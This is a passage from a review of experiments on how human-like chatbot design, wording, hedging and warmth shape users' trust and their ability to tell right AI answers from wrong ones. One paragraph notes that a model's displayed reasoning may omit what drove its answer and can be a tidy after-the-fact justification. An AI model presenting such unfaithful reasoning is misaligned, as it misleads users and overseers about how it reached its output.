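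The first set alone raised the rating for human-likeness by 0.20 points on the five-point scale, and the second alone raised it by 0.18. Together they raised it by 0.39, about the sum of the separate effects. This combined effect was little more than half the gap between the two groups of countries. Seven of the ten ratings rose, but those for intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly.

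Trust did not rise overall either. In a game where participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, they entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like version as to the least, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues could rule out all but a very small difference. Participants did write more to the human-like chatbot, but its replies were also longer, which may have encouraged them to write more.

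The results varied by country. In Brazil, human-like design increased people's stated trust in the chatbot, their wish to use it again and their tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, all three fell when the chatbot had the human-like appearance and informal style without the added warmth. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may notice more readily when a human-like machine seems fake because they are familiar with such machines.

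These differences between countries need to be replicated before anyone designs around them. Each design had only about 100 people per country. Comparing three designs with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries makes 108 comparisons, of which about five would look significant by chance alone. According to the paper's abstract, human-like design reliably increased anthropomorphism in every country, but in the separate analyses, human-likeness increased significantly in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

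The trust result also comes from casual conversations, where users have less to lose than when they are deciding whether to take ibuprofen. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that medical advice might produce a different result.

### Whether conversation is enough

The least human-like chatbot in that study still answered questions, followed the subject and took turns. Participants most often mentioned flow and perspective, and a risk score has neither. Conversation itself plausibly accounts for most of what users attribute to a chatbot, but the study can't prove this because every participant had a conversation.

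Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, make the stronger claim that conversation alone can be enough to make users anthropomorphize a chatbot. They reviewed 35 studies of children using language-model chatbots. In ten of these, the chatbot appeared as something other than a human, such as an emu, a penguin, a friendly tree or a lagoon, and children still treated it as a social being. They write that "the conversational layer is the anthropomorphic layer" and warn that a robot face may do less to discourage anthropomorphism than designers expect.

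The ten studies support a weaker conclusion, that a chatbot doesn't need to look human. They don't show that conversation would have the same effect without a character. A talking tree has no human body, but it has a cartoon face and a character, and children know many talking animals from stories. Some of the chatbots also had voices or moved in time with their speech. Most of the studies were short and had no long-term follow-up.

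Some children said that people had programmed the chatbot and still asked about its favorite color, so their responses did not always involve a mistaken belief. Jayathilake and Ma describe this as willingly joining in with an illusion, which is close to the idea that people engage with a depicted character while knowing it is a machine.

*Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis that compared robots, chatbots and voice assistants, also found that users saw roughly the same kind of mind in all of them, whatever their physical or behavioral traits, and thought it different from a human mind. Performance seemed to matter more to trust than human-like features did. All of these systems interact with the user, so the comparison again leaves out screens that only display a result.

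### What people hear about a system beforehand

A company can also change how it describes a product without changing the interface. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports an experiment in which 470 American adults without expertise in AI watched one of three short videos or no video. One video presented language models as machines, another as tools, and the third as possible companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

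The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings rose for cognitive capacities such as remembering things (from 4.47 to 5.00) and for a set that included intentions and free will (from 1.62 to 2.15). Ratings for bodily capacities stayed just above 1. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers had also drawn conclusions about capacities it didn't mention.

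The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings compared with no video. Ratings of intentions and free will could hardly have fallen, since most people already rated them close to the minimum. The cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall but did not. It may be easier to persuade people that a language model has more of a mind than that it has less. People may also have rated its memory and reasoning by what it can do, in which case an explanation of the machinery would give them no reason to change their ratings.

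The companion video increased how much mind people attributed to language models, but its viewers trusted the models' output less than people who watched the tool video did, with averages of 4.31 and 4.77 out of 7. In a second experiment nine months later, 604 people answered factual questions with help from an AI system. All four groups agreed with its answers about equally often, between 74 and 77 percent of the time. The machine video made a difference only when the AI's explanation contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had watched it agreed 57 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent across all groups.

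The second experiment also confirmed the effect on the mental capacities people attributed to the AI. Among participants who saw the companion video, those who had already used the AI's answers rated its cognitive capacities lower than those who had not (5.41 vs. 5.83). Many of the answers were wrong or inconsistent, and seeing them may have corrected the impression the video gave.

Changing only the vocabulary of a description seems to have much less effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 people answer questions before and after reading several pages of articles. Most read about language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions with the same substance. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms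 behind them".

The questions covered 13 outcomes, such as who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether people might lose control of it. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect of human-like language for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other.

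To check that reading could change opinions, the researchers gave 97 of the participants articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers came to see AI's effect on society much less favorably (Bayes factor above 147,000). The experiment could therefore detect a change in opinion, and the articles' arguments had an effect that the choice of verbs did not.

An earlier study found a similar result for trust. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between pairs of invented products, one described in human-like terms and the other not. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the product with the human-like description.

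These null results are compatible with the companion experiment because the companion video changed the message, telling viewers that a language model could be a social partner, whereas Hou and colleagues changed only the wording. The two experiments also addressed different questions, since a reader could come to believe that a language model thinks and still hold the developer responsible for its mistakes.

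Hou and colleagues measured attribution only indirectly, by asking people to describe a conversation between a human and a chatbot. Those who had read human-like descriptions of language models did not start using more such language themselves. The study tested a single reading session, so it can't rule out an effect of seeing the same words every day for years.

### Pauses, typing effects and visible reasoning

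Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying them a few words at a time. This partly reflects how a language model works, since it generates text in sequence, but it also looks rather like someone typing. The same advice might seem more like a document if it appeared all at once, although none of the experiments on wording, conversation or framing tested this.

There is a little more evidence on pauses. Response speed was among the things people mentioned most in the ten-country study, but the researchers changed it together with the name, emoji and tone. Reani and colleagues likewise included "thinking" dots as part of a writing style, so neither experiment shows what a delay does by itself. Jansen, Qui and colleagues gave a chatbot typos and delays and found no significant change in users' engagement, although an empathetic version did make a difference. They did not measure whether users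 saw a mind in the chatbot.

Signs of a writing process can make an agent seem more human. In *Imperfectly Human*, customer service agents who corrected a typo seemed more human and more helpful to people than agents who made no typo or left one uncorrected. A correction suggests that someone has reread the message. A pause can also suggest a state of mind. In the studies Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, some children said a chatbot was silent because it was tired, hungry or dead.

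The word "thinking" is harder to judge because it may be partly accurate. Many current models generate a passage of reasoning before they answer, and some products show this text or a summary of it. The model then generates its answer from both the question and the reasoning. If the reasoning includes the possibility that the woman also takes a water pill, the answer is more likely to include a warning about her kidneys. The best argument for treating this text as a kind of thought is that it can change the answer in the way a person's working does.

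The main objection is that the text does not record the computation that produced it. It may omit things that influenced the answer, and a model can generate a tidy justification for an answer it would have given anyway. The woman could be right that the system took her tablets into account but wrong to assume that the steps on the screen fully explain the answer. Neither point establishes whether the system experiences anything.

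Visible reasoning can still be useful to a reader who has no opinion about machine minds. If it lists her dose as one tablet a day and she takes two, she has found a mistake that the final answer might have hidden. The label "Thinking" gives her nothing to check. A label such as "Looking up interactions with your tablets" would tell her more, if the system was really doing that. None of the experiments on chatbot design or framing tested such labels separately. Researchers could test them by showing the same pause and answer under "Thinking", "Calculating" or no label.

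### An experiment that varies chat and wording separately

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to vary the format and the wording independently while keeping the information fixed. All participants could choose the same question about ibuprofen from a list and learn that an AI system had written the answer. Half would then see a chat in which they could choose two follow-up questions, while the other half would see the same three passages under headings on a single page. Within each half, some would read human-like wording and others plain wording.

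| | Human-like wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | "I'd check with a pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure." | "Check with a pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure." |
| Page | The same sentence under a heading | The same sentence under a heading |

Pharmacists would have to confirm that both wordings give the same facts with the same certainty. All the text should appear at once, so streaming and delays don't affect the comparison. The chat should have no name or picture.

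The competing views predict different results:

| View | Effect of plain wording | Effect of replacing the chat with a page |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like cues trigger attribution | Lower | Lower, because turn-taking is also a cue |
| Conversation is the main cue | Little change | Much lower |
| Users supply most of the meaning | Little change | Little change, with large differences between users |

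Researchers should ask participants to rate human-likeness and to say whether the advice applied to them, whether anyone meant it for them, and whether the system could plan or feel. Researchers could measure authority by asking participants to choose a painkiller for someone with the same condition. They should also record each participant's earlier use of chatbots.

If wording had the same effect as writing style did in the financial study, about 0.18 standard deviations, the experiment would need roughly 1,000 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Wording might matter only in a chat, where "I" seems to refer to the partner who is answering. Detecting a difference of that size between the effect of wording in a chat and its effect on a page would take about 4,000 people.

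## Whether less human-like interfaces lead users to judge output better

Rewriting a chatbot's replies may make it seem slightly less human, but this benefits users only if they also get better at telling good advice from bad. Accuracy measures this ability by how often people accept output that is right and reject output that is wrong. Many studies instead measure trust, which is a general opinion of a system that people usually report on a questionnaire, or perceived credibility, which is how believable someone finds a particular message.

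Trust can fall without any gain in accuracy. Suppose one group reads a set of answers in a chat window and another group reads the same answers on a plain page, with these invented results:

| | Chat window | Plain page |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 30% |
| Correct decisions if half the answers are right | 70% | 70% |
| Correct decisions if nine in ten answers are right | 86% | 70% |

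Readers of the plain page accept fewer answers, so they would probably report less trust in the system on a questionnaire. But if half the answers are right, they make as many correct decisions as the chat users, because they reject as many additional right answers as wrong ones. If nine in ten are right, they make 16 fewer correct decisions in every hundred. Current AI systems get most everyday questions right, so a design that only made people more suspicious would do harm. A useful design has to widen the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones (the first two rows), which researchers call discernment.

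### The same facts on a page, in a chat and by voice

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) measured discernment in two experiments with 1,222 people. Participants received short answers to questions such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. Some read them as an encyclopedia entry, some watched a recording of ChatGPT typing them, and some heard an Alexa speaker read them aloud. Half the answers were accurate, and the researchers had added errors to the rest. One error was the advice to make loud noises when meeting a wolf so that it won't notice you.

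In both experiments, people who listened to the answers were worse at telling accurate ones from inaccurate ones than people who read the encyclopedia page. People who used the typed chat did significantly worse than page readers in the second experiment, but not in the first. In the second experiment, removing brand names such as ChatGPT or Wikipedia made no difference.

A listener can't go back and reread a sentence, which may be enough to explain the result for voice. Anderl and colleagues think conversation also matters, because people expect a conversation partner to be truthful. To measure social presence, they asked participants how much they had felt they were interacting with an intelligent being. In the first experiment, the average ratings on a seven-point scale were 3.72 for the chat, 3.41 for the voice and 2.49 for the page.

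They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. It multiplies the format's effect on social presence by the strength of the link between social presence and credibility. By this estimate, social presence accounted for some of the extra credibility of the conversational formats in both experiments. But the researchers didn't vary social presence. They asked about it after participants had rated all the answers, and someone who has just found a source convincing may be more willing to call it intelligent. The analysis also covers only how credible the answers seemed overall, so it doesn't explain why people were worse at spotting the mistakes.

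A better test of whether conversation matters would vary how conversational the same chatbot is. Anderl and colleagues cite a study that came close. It found no difference in credibility among Wikipedia, ChatGPT and plain text when ChatGPT was less noticeably conversational.

Participants considered online encyclopedias more trustworthy in general than either kind of agent, yet they found the same facts more credible when an agent delivered them. A company that asked only about general trust would have concluded that people were wary of its chatbot. The encyclopedia's good reputation can't easily explain its lower credibility ratings, since a good reputation should have raised them. However, readers may hold an encyclopedia to a higher standard and object more strongly to nonsense in it.

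### False health claims in an article, a chatbot and a forum

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, made a similar comparison with health claims. They showed each of 405 people two true texts and two false ones as screenshots in a single format, which was an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a discussion forum. Participants rated the texts' credibility from 1 to 5. One false text claimed that 80 percent of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. A patient who believed it might stop taking their tablets.

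| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

The chatbot had no significant overall advantage over the article, with average ratings of 2.82 and 2.67. The effect of format depended on whether the text was true, which statisticians call an interaction. True texts were rated about the same in every format, but false texts were rated about 0.4 points higher in the chatbot format than in the article, and about 0.7 points higher in the forum. The gap between true and false texts was therefore about half as large in the chatbot as in the article. On average, readers still leaned against the false texts, rating them below the midpoint of 3 in every format.

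The false texts received their highest ratings in the forum format, where the posts appeared to come from people. This fits the idea that a sense of contact with someone makes people less critical. It fits less well with the machine heuristic, which would lead us to expect the highest ratings for the chatbot. But the forum screenshots also showed a username that suggested health expertise, and the article had a photograph and sharing buttons, so the formats differed in more than how conversational they were.

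The study used only two texts of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of falsehood from the effects of other differences between the texts. A claim about urine therapy may suit a forum better than a report that vitamin C doesn't prevent infections. One of the "true" claims, that a warm foot bath helps to reduce a fever, rests on limited evidence. Anderl and colleagues avoided the problem of differing topics by writing an accurate and an inaccurate version of each answer.

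The sample was also narrow. Most of the people who entered the study were students, four in five of the final participants were women, and everyone read the texts in Polish. Participants couldn't ask the chatbot anything or look up a claim. How often they used chatbots had no relation to how credible they found the ChatGPT texts, so experience did not seem to make them more skeptical.

### A wrong summary above the search results

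An interface can mislead people even if it has no name or face and doesn't converse with them. In *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), 261 people searched for the answer to a medical question, such as whether traction helps low back pain. One group saw ordinary search results. Another also saw an AI-written summary above them, which the researchers had instructed a model to get wrong. A third group had the wrong summary and a chatbot that coached people in judging sources but refused to answer the question.

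| Search page | Answered correctly | Confidence (1–7) | Opened at least one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 65.9% | 5.33 | 85.2% |
| Wrong summary above the links | 43.2% | 5.27 | 64.2% |
| Wrong summary, links and coaching chatbot | 52.2% | 5.08 | 42.4% |

The wrong summary lowered the share of correct answers by more than 20 percentage points, but people felt about as confident as before. The study doesn't show whether a chatbot would have misled people more, because nobody received the same wrong answer from one.

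Coaching didn't clearly help. People spent about three minutes with the chatbot on average, and fewer than half opened any search result. Several complained that it kept asking questions instead of giving answers. Across all groups, people who opened a result were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those who didn't. However, careful people may be more likely both to open results and to be right.

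People seem to prefer a positive answer even when no machine has recommended it. In the plain list of links, results that answered only "yes" were about twice as common as results that answered only "no", but they received 97 percent of the first clicks on the two kinds combined.

### Ten answers at once

Swoopes and colleagues put ten answers to the same question on one screen, a format that no human conversation partner could imitate. Their 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, each saw one answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in matching colors. Questionnaires showed no significant difference in trust or anthropomorphism across the three formats.

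In interviews, however, people said they compared the answers. One participant who saw conflicting solutions to the puzzle about the three girls decided that the system had "no idea what it's talking about", but would have been more inclined to trust a single answer. Another said "I wouldn't even check Google" after repeatedly getting the same answer about whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn.

Average trust is a poor measure of this design. If trust falls when answers conflict and rises when they agree, the average may not change, even though people have learned something about each answer. Agreement can also mislead, since most of the answers to the puzzle began with the wrong name. Variation didn't always make the system seem more mechanical. One participant rated it "Very lifelike" because its responses varied, and another pointed out that a person asked the same question ten times would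 also vary the answer.

Nineteen people are too few to show that the format has no effect. Suppose the changes in people's trust ratings between one answer and ten have a standard deviation of one point. The margin of error for the average change is then 2.1 × 1/√19, or about 0.48 points. If the measured average were zero, the true effect could still be anything from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about half a point. That range includes the 0.29-point effect of writing style in the study of financial chatbots. Swoopes and colleagues would have needed about 200 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations.

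### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Some human-like wording gives users useful information. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether expressions of doubt work better with or without the word "I". They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let everyone search the web. One group saw no AI answers. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In one of these three groups, the answers expressed no doubt. In the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, which was personal for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

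| | No hedges | Personal hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Rated human-likeness (1–5) | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.13 | – |

Personal hedges, such as "I'm not sure", raised users' accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges raised it by four, which could be chance. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of hedge was not significant either, so these results don't establish that the word "I" mattered. Personal hedges made people less willing to use the system but didn't make it seem more human. A designer who deleted "I'm not sure" to reduce anthropomorphism might therefore remove the warning without making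 the system seem less human.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* also compares hedged and unhedged answers within the same group. In this comparison, when the AI was wrong, an impersonal hedge raised users' accuracy more (from 32.8 to 48.0 percent) than a personal one did (from 43.6 to 52.0 percent). But the impersonal hedge also led users to reject more of the AI's correct answers, lowering their accuracy on those questions from 94.8 to 83.1 percent, while the personal hedge lowered it by only a few points.

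The group with personal hedges was also more careful about wrong answers that had no hedge. "I'm not sure" may therefore lower people's opinion of the whole system, while "It's not clear" makes them doubt mainly the one answer. Participants' explanations for the hedges fit this idea, since people who read personal hedges were more likely to mention the system's limitations, and people who read impersonal ones were more likely to mention conflicting information or a hard question. Kim and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs a new test.

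The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. Readers who took a hedge as a reason to check an answer could still benefit, but a system that hedged mainly when it was wrong should help them more.

People without AI did best, but the AI that the others used was wrong half the time. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right 95 percent of the time, those given unhedged answers would be correct in about 86 percent of cases (0.95 × 88.5 + 0.05 × 33.0). The figure would be 88 percent with personal hedges and 77 percent without AI. On these numbers, even the unhedged AI helps once it is right about three times in four.

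Whether people rely on an answer seems to depend more on how much doubt its opening phrase expresses than on whether that phrase includes "I". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 percent of the time, the same rate as for "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's". The rate was 92 percent for both "I'm completely sure it's" and "With high certainty it's".

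*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a later test of hedging, in which people decided whether to accept an AI's moves in a board task. Hedged wording made the AI seem less confident and reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 20.7 percentage points, though this reduction was barely statistically significant. Hedging also helped people tell right moves from wrong ones. Access to the board improved their decisions too, but didn't change how confident the AI seemed. People can therefore judge output better without forming a different impression of the machine.

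*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models should express doubt in ways based on human communication. Results for more mechanical displays give this proposal some support. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty token by token led people to agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. A more structured display led them to click fewer links and search the web less, possibly because they treated the AI's account of its uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

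### Warmth, competence and voice

A chatbot's warmth and competence affect users' judgments differently. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to write with low, medium or high warmth and competence. Raising warmth from low to high increased the chatbot's perceived human-likeness by 1.31 points and trust by 0.60 on a seven-point scale. The same change in competence increased trust by 2.31 points and had no significant effect on perceived human-likeness.

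These figures suggest that a colder Clara would seem much less human but only a little less trustworthy. This fits with the ten-country study, in which more human-like chatbots did not get more trust overall. But Kadambi and colleagues recorded only people's impressions and did not test whether anyone could tell right answers from wrong ones. People might have trusted a chatbot just as much if it sounded competent while making mistakes.

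Some people say they would accept mistakes in exchange for a pleasant manner. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) asked 173 Americans who used Google every day whether they would prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like, despite incorrect or misleading information. Those who also used ChatGPT daily leaned toward agreeing, averaging 3.52 out of 5, while the others averaged 2.72. Answers might depend on the subject, since someone could accept errors in a film recommendation but not in medical advice.

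The same researchers then tested how people behave in an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). In it, 199 people answered six hard factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three. Half used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and gave the same answers with emojis and emotional words. Everyone could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

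People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. This is the most direct evidence that a less human-like manner can reduce overreliance, because the facts were the same for both chatbots and the researchers recorded people's choices. People still rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so removing emojis and compliments evidently left much of the friendly impression.

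Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on the person. Some checked everything, including correct answers, and others never saw a reason to check. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, found a similar pattern among students who could use an AI assistant to manage a website. Individual differences accounted for about half the variation in how much they used it. If such habits matter more than the interface, a plainer design may change little for people who never check.

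Voice may affect judgments about risk as well as facts. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users. People who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and people who enjoyed it more saw less security risk. The survey can't show whether the enjoyment or the impression of human-likeness came first, since people who already enjoy a device may describe it in more human terms. In the experiments by Anderl and colleagues, people enjoyed the voice least but found it more credible than the page, so enjoyment can't be the only reason voices persuade.

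### Testing judgment over weeks of use

Most of these experiments took place in a single session, and in many of them the system was wrong at least half the time. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which tested reactions to prepared answers, warns that such an experiment does not study how people interact with a language model. It also says that its fictional system's 50 percent accuracy is far below that of real systems. When Yazan and colleagues looked for questions that a chatbot would get wrong, they found that newer models could answer most of the questions that earlier models had gotten wrong.

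Rare mistakes create a different problem for users. After three weeks of correct answers, a user has good reason to stop checking and may then miss a serious mistake, whereas a wrong answer every few minutes would soon have made them suspicious.

A better test would follow people for at least a month while they asked their own questions. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of three versions of the same model: an assistant with a name and a friendly manner, a plain chat, or a page without conversation. Another group would use ordinary search. The software would record whether people opened a source, asked elsewhere or changed a decision. Experts who didn't know which version had produced an answer would judge whether it was right.

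If a model were right 95 percent of the time, someone who asked it five questions a day for four weeks would get about seven wrong answers out of 140. People might also ask different questions in different versions of the interface. To make the comparison fair, researchers could add some identical questions to each version, with prepared right and wrong answers, and compare how often people accepted each kind. These questions should concern harmless subjects, not medicines such as ibuprofen, and researchers should correct each wrong answer soon after participants see it.

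Results for the first and last weeks should also be reported separately. If Heyselaar is right that social responses to machines fade as the novelty wears off, any effect the friendly assistant has in making mistakes more believable should gradually shrink. Anderl and colleagues suggest instead that social presence may grow as people get used to an agent, in which case the harm would increase.
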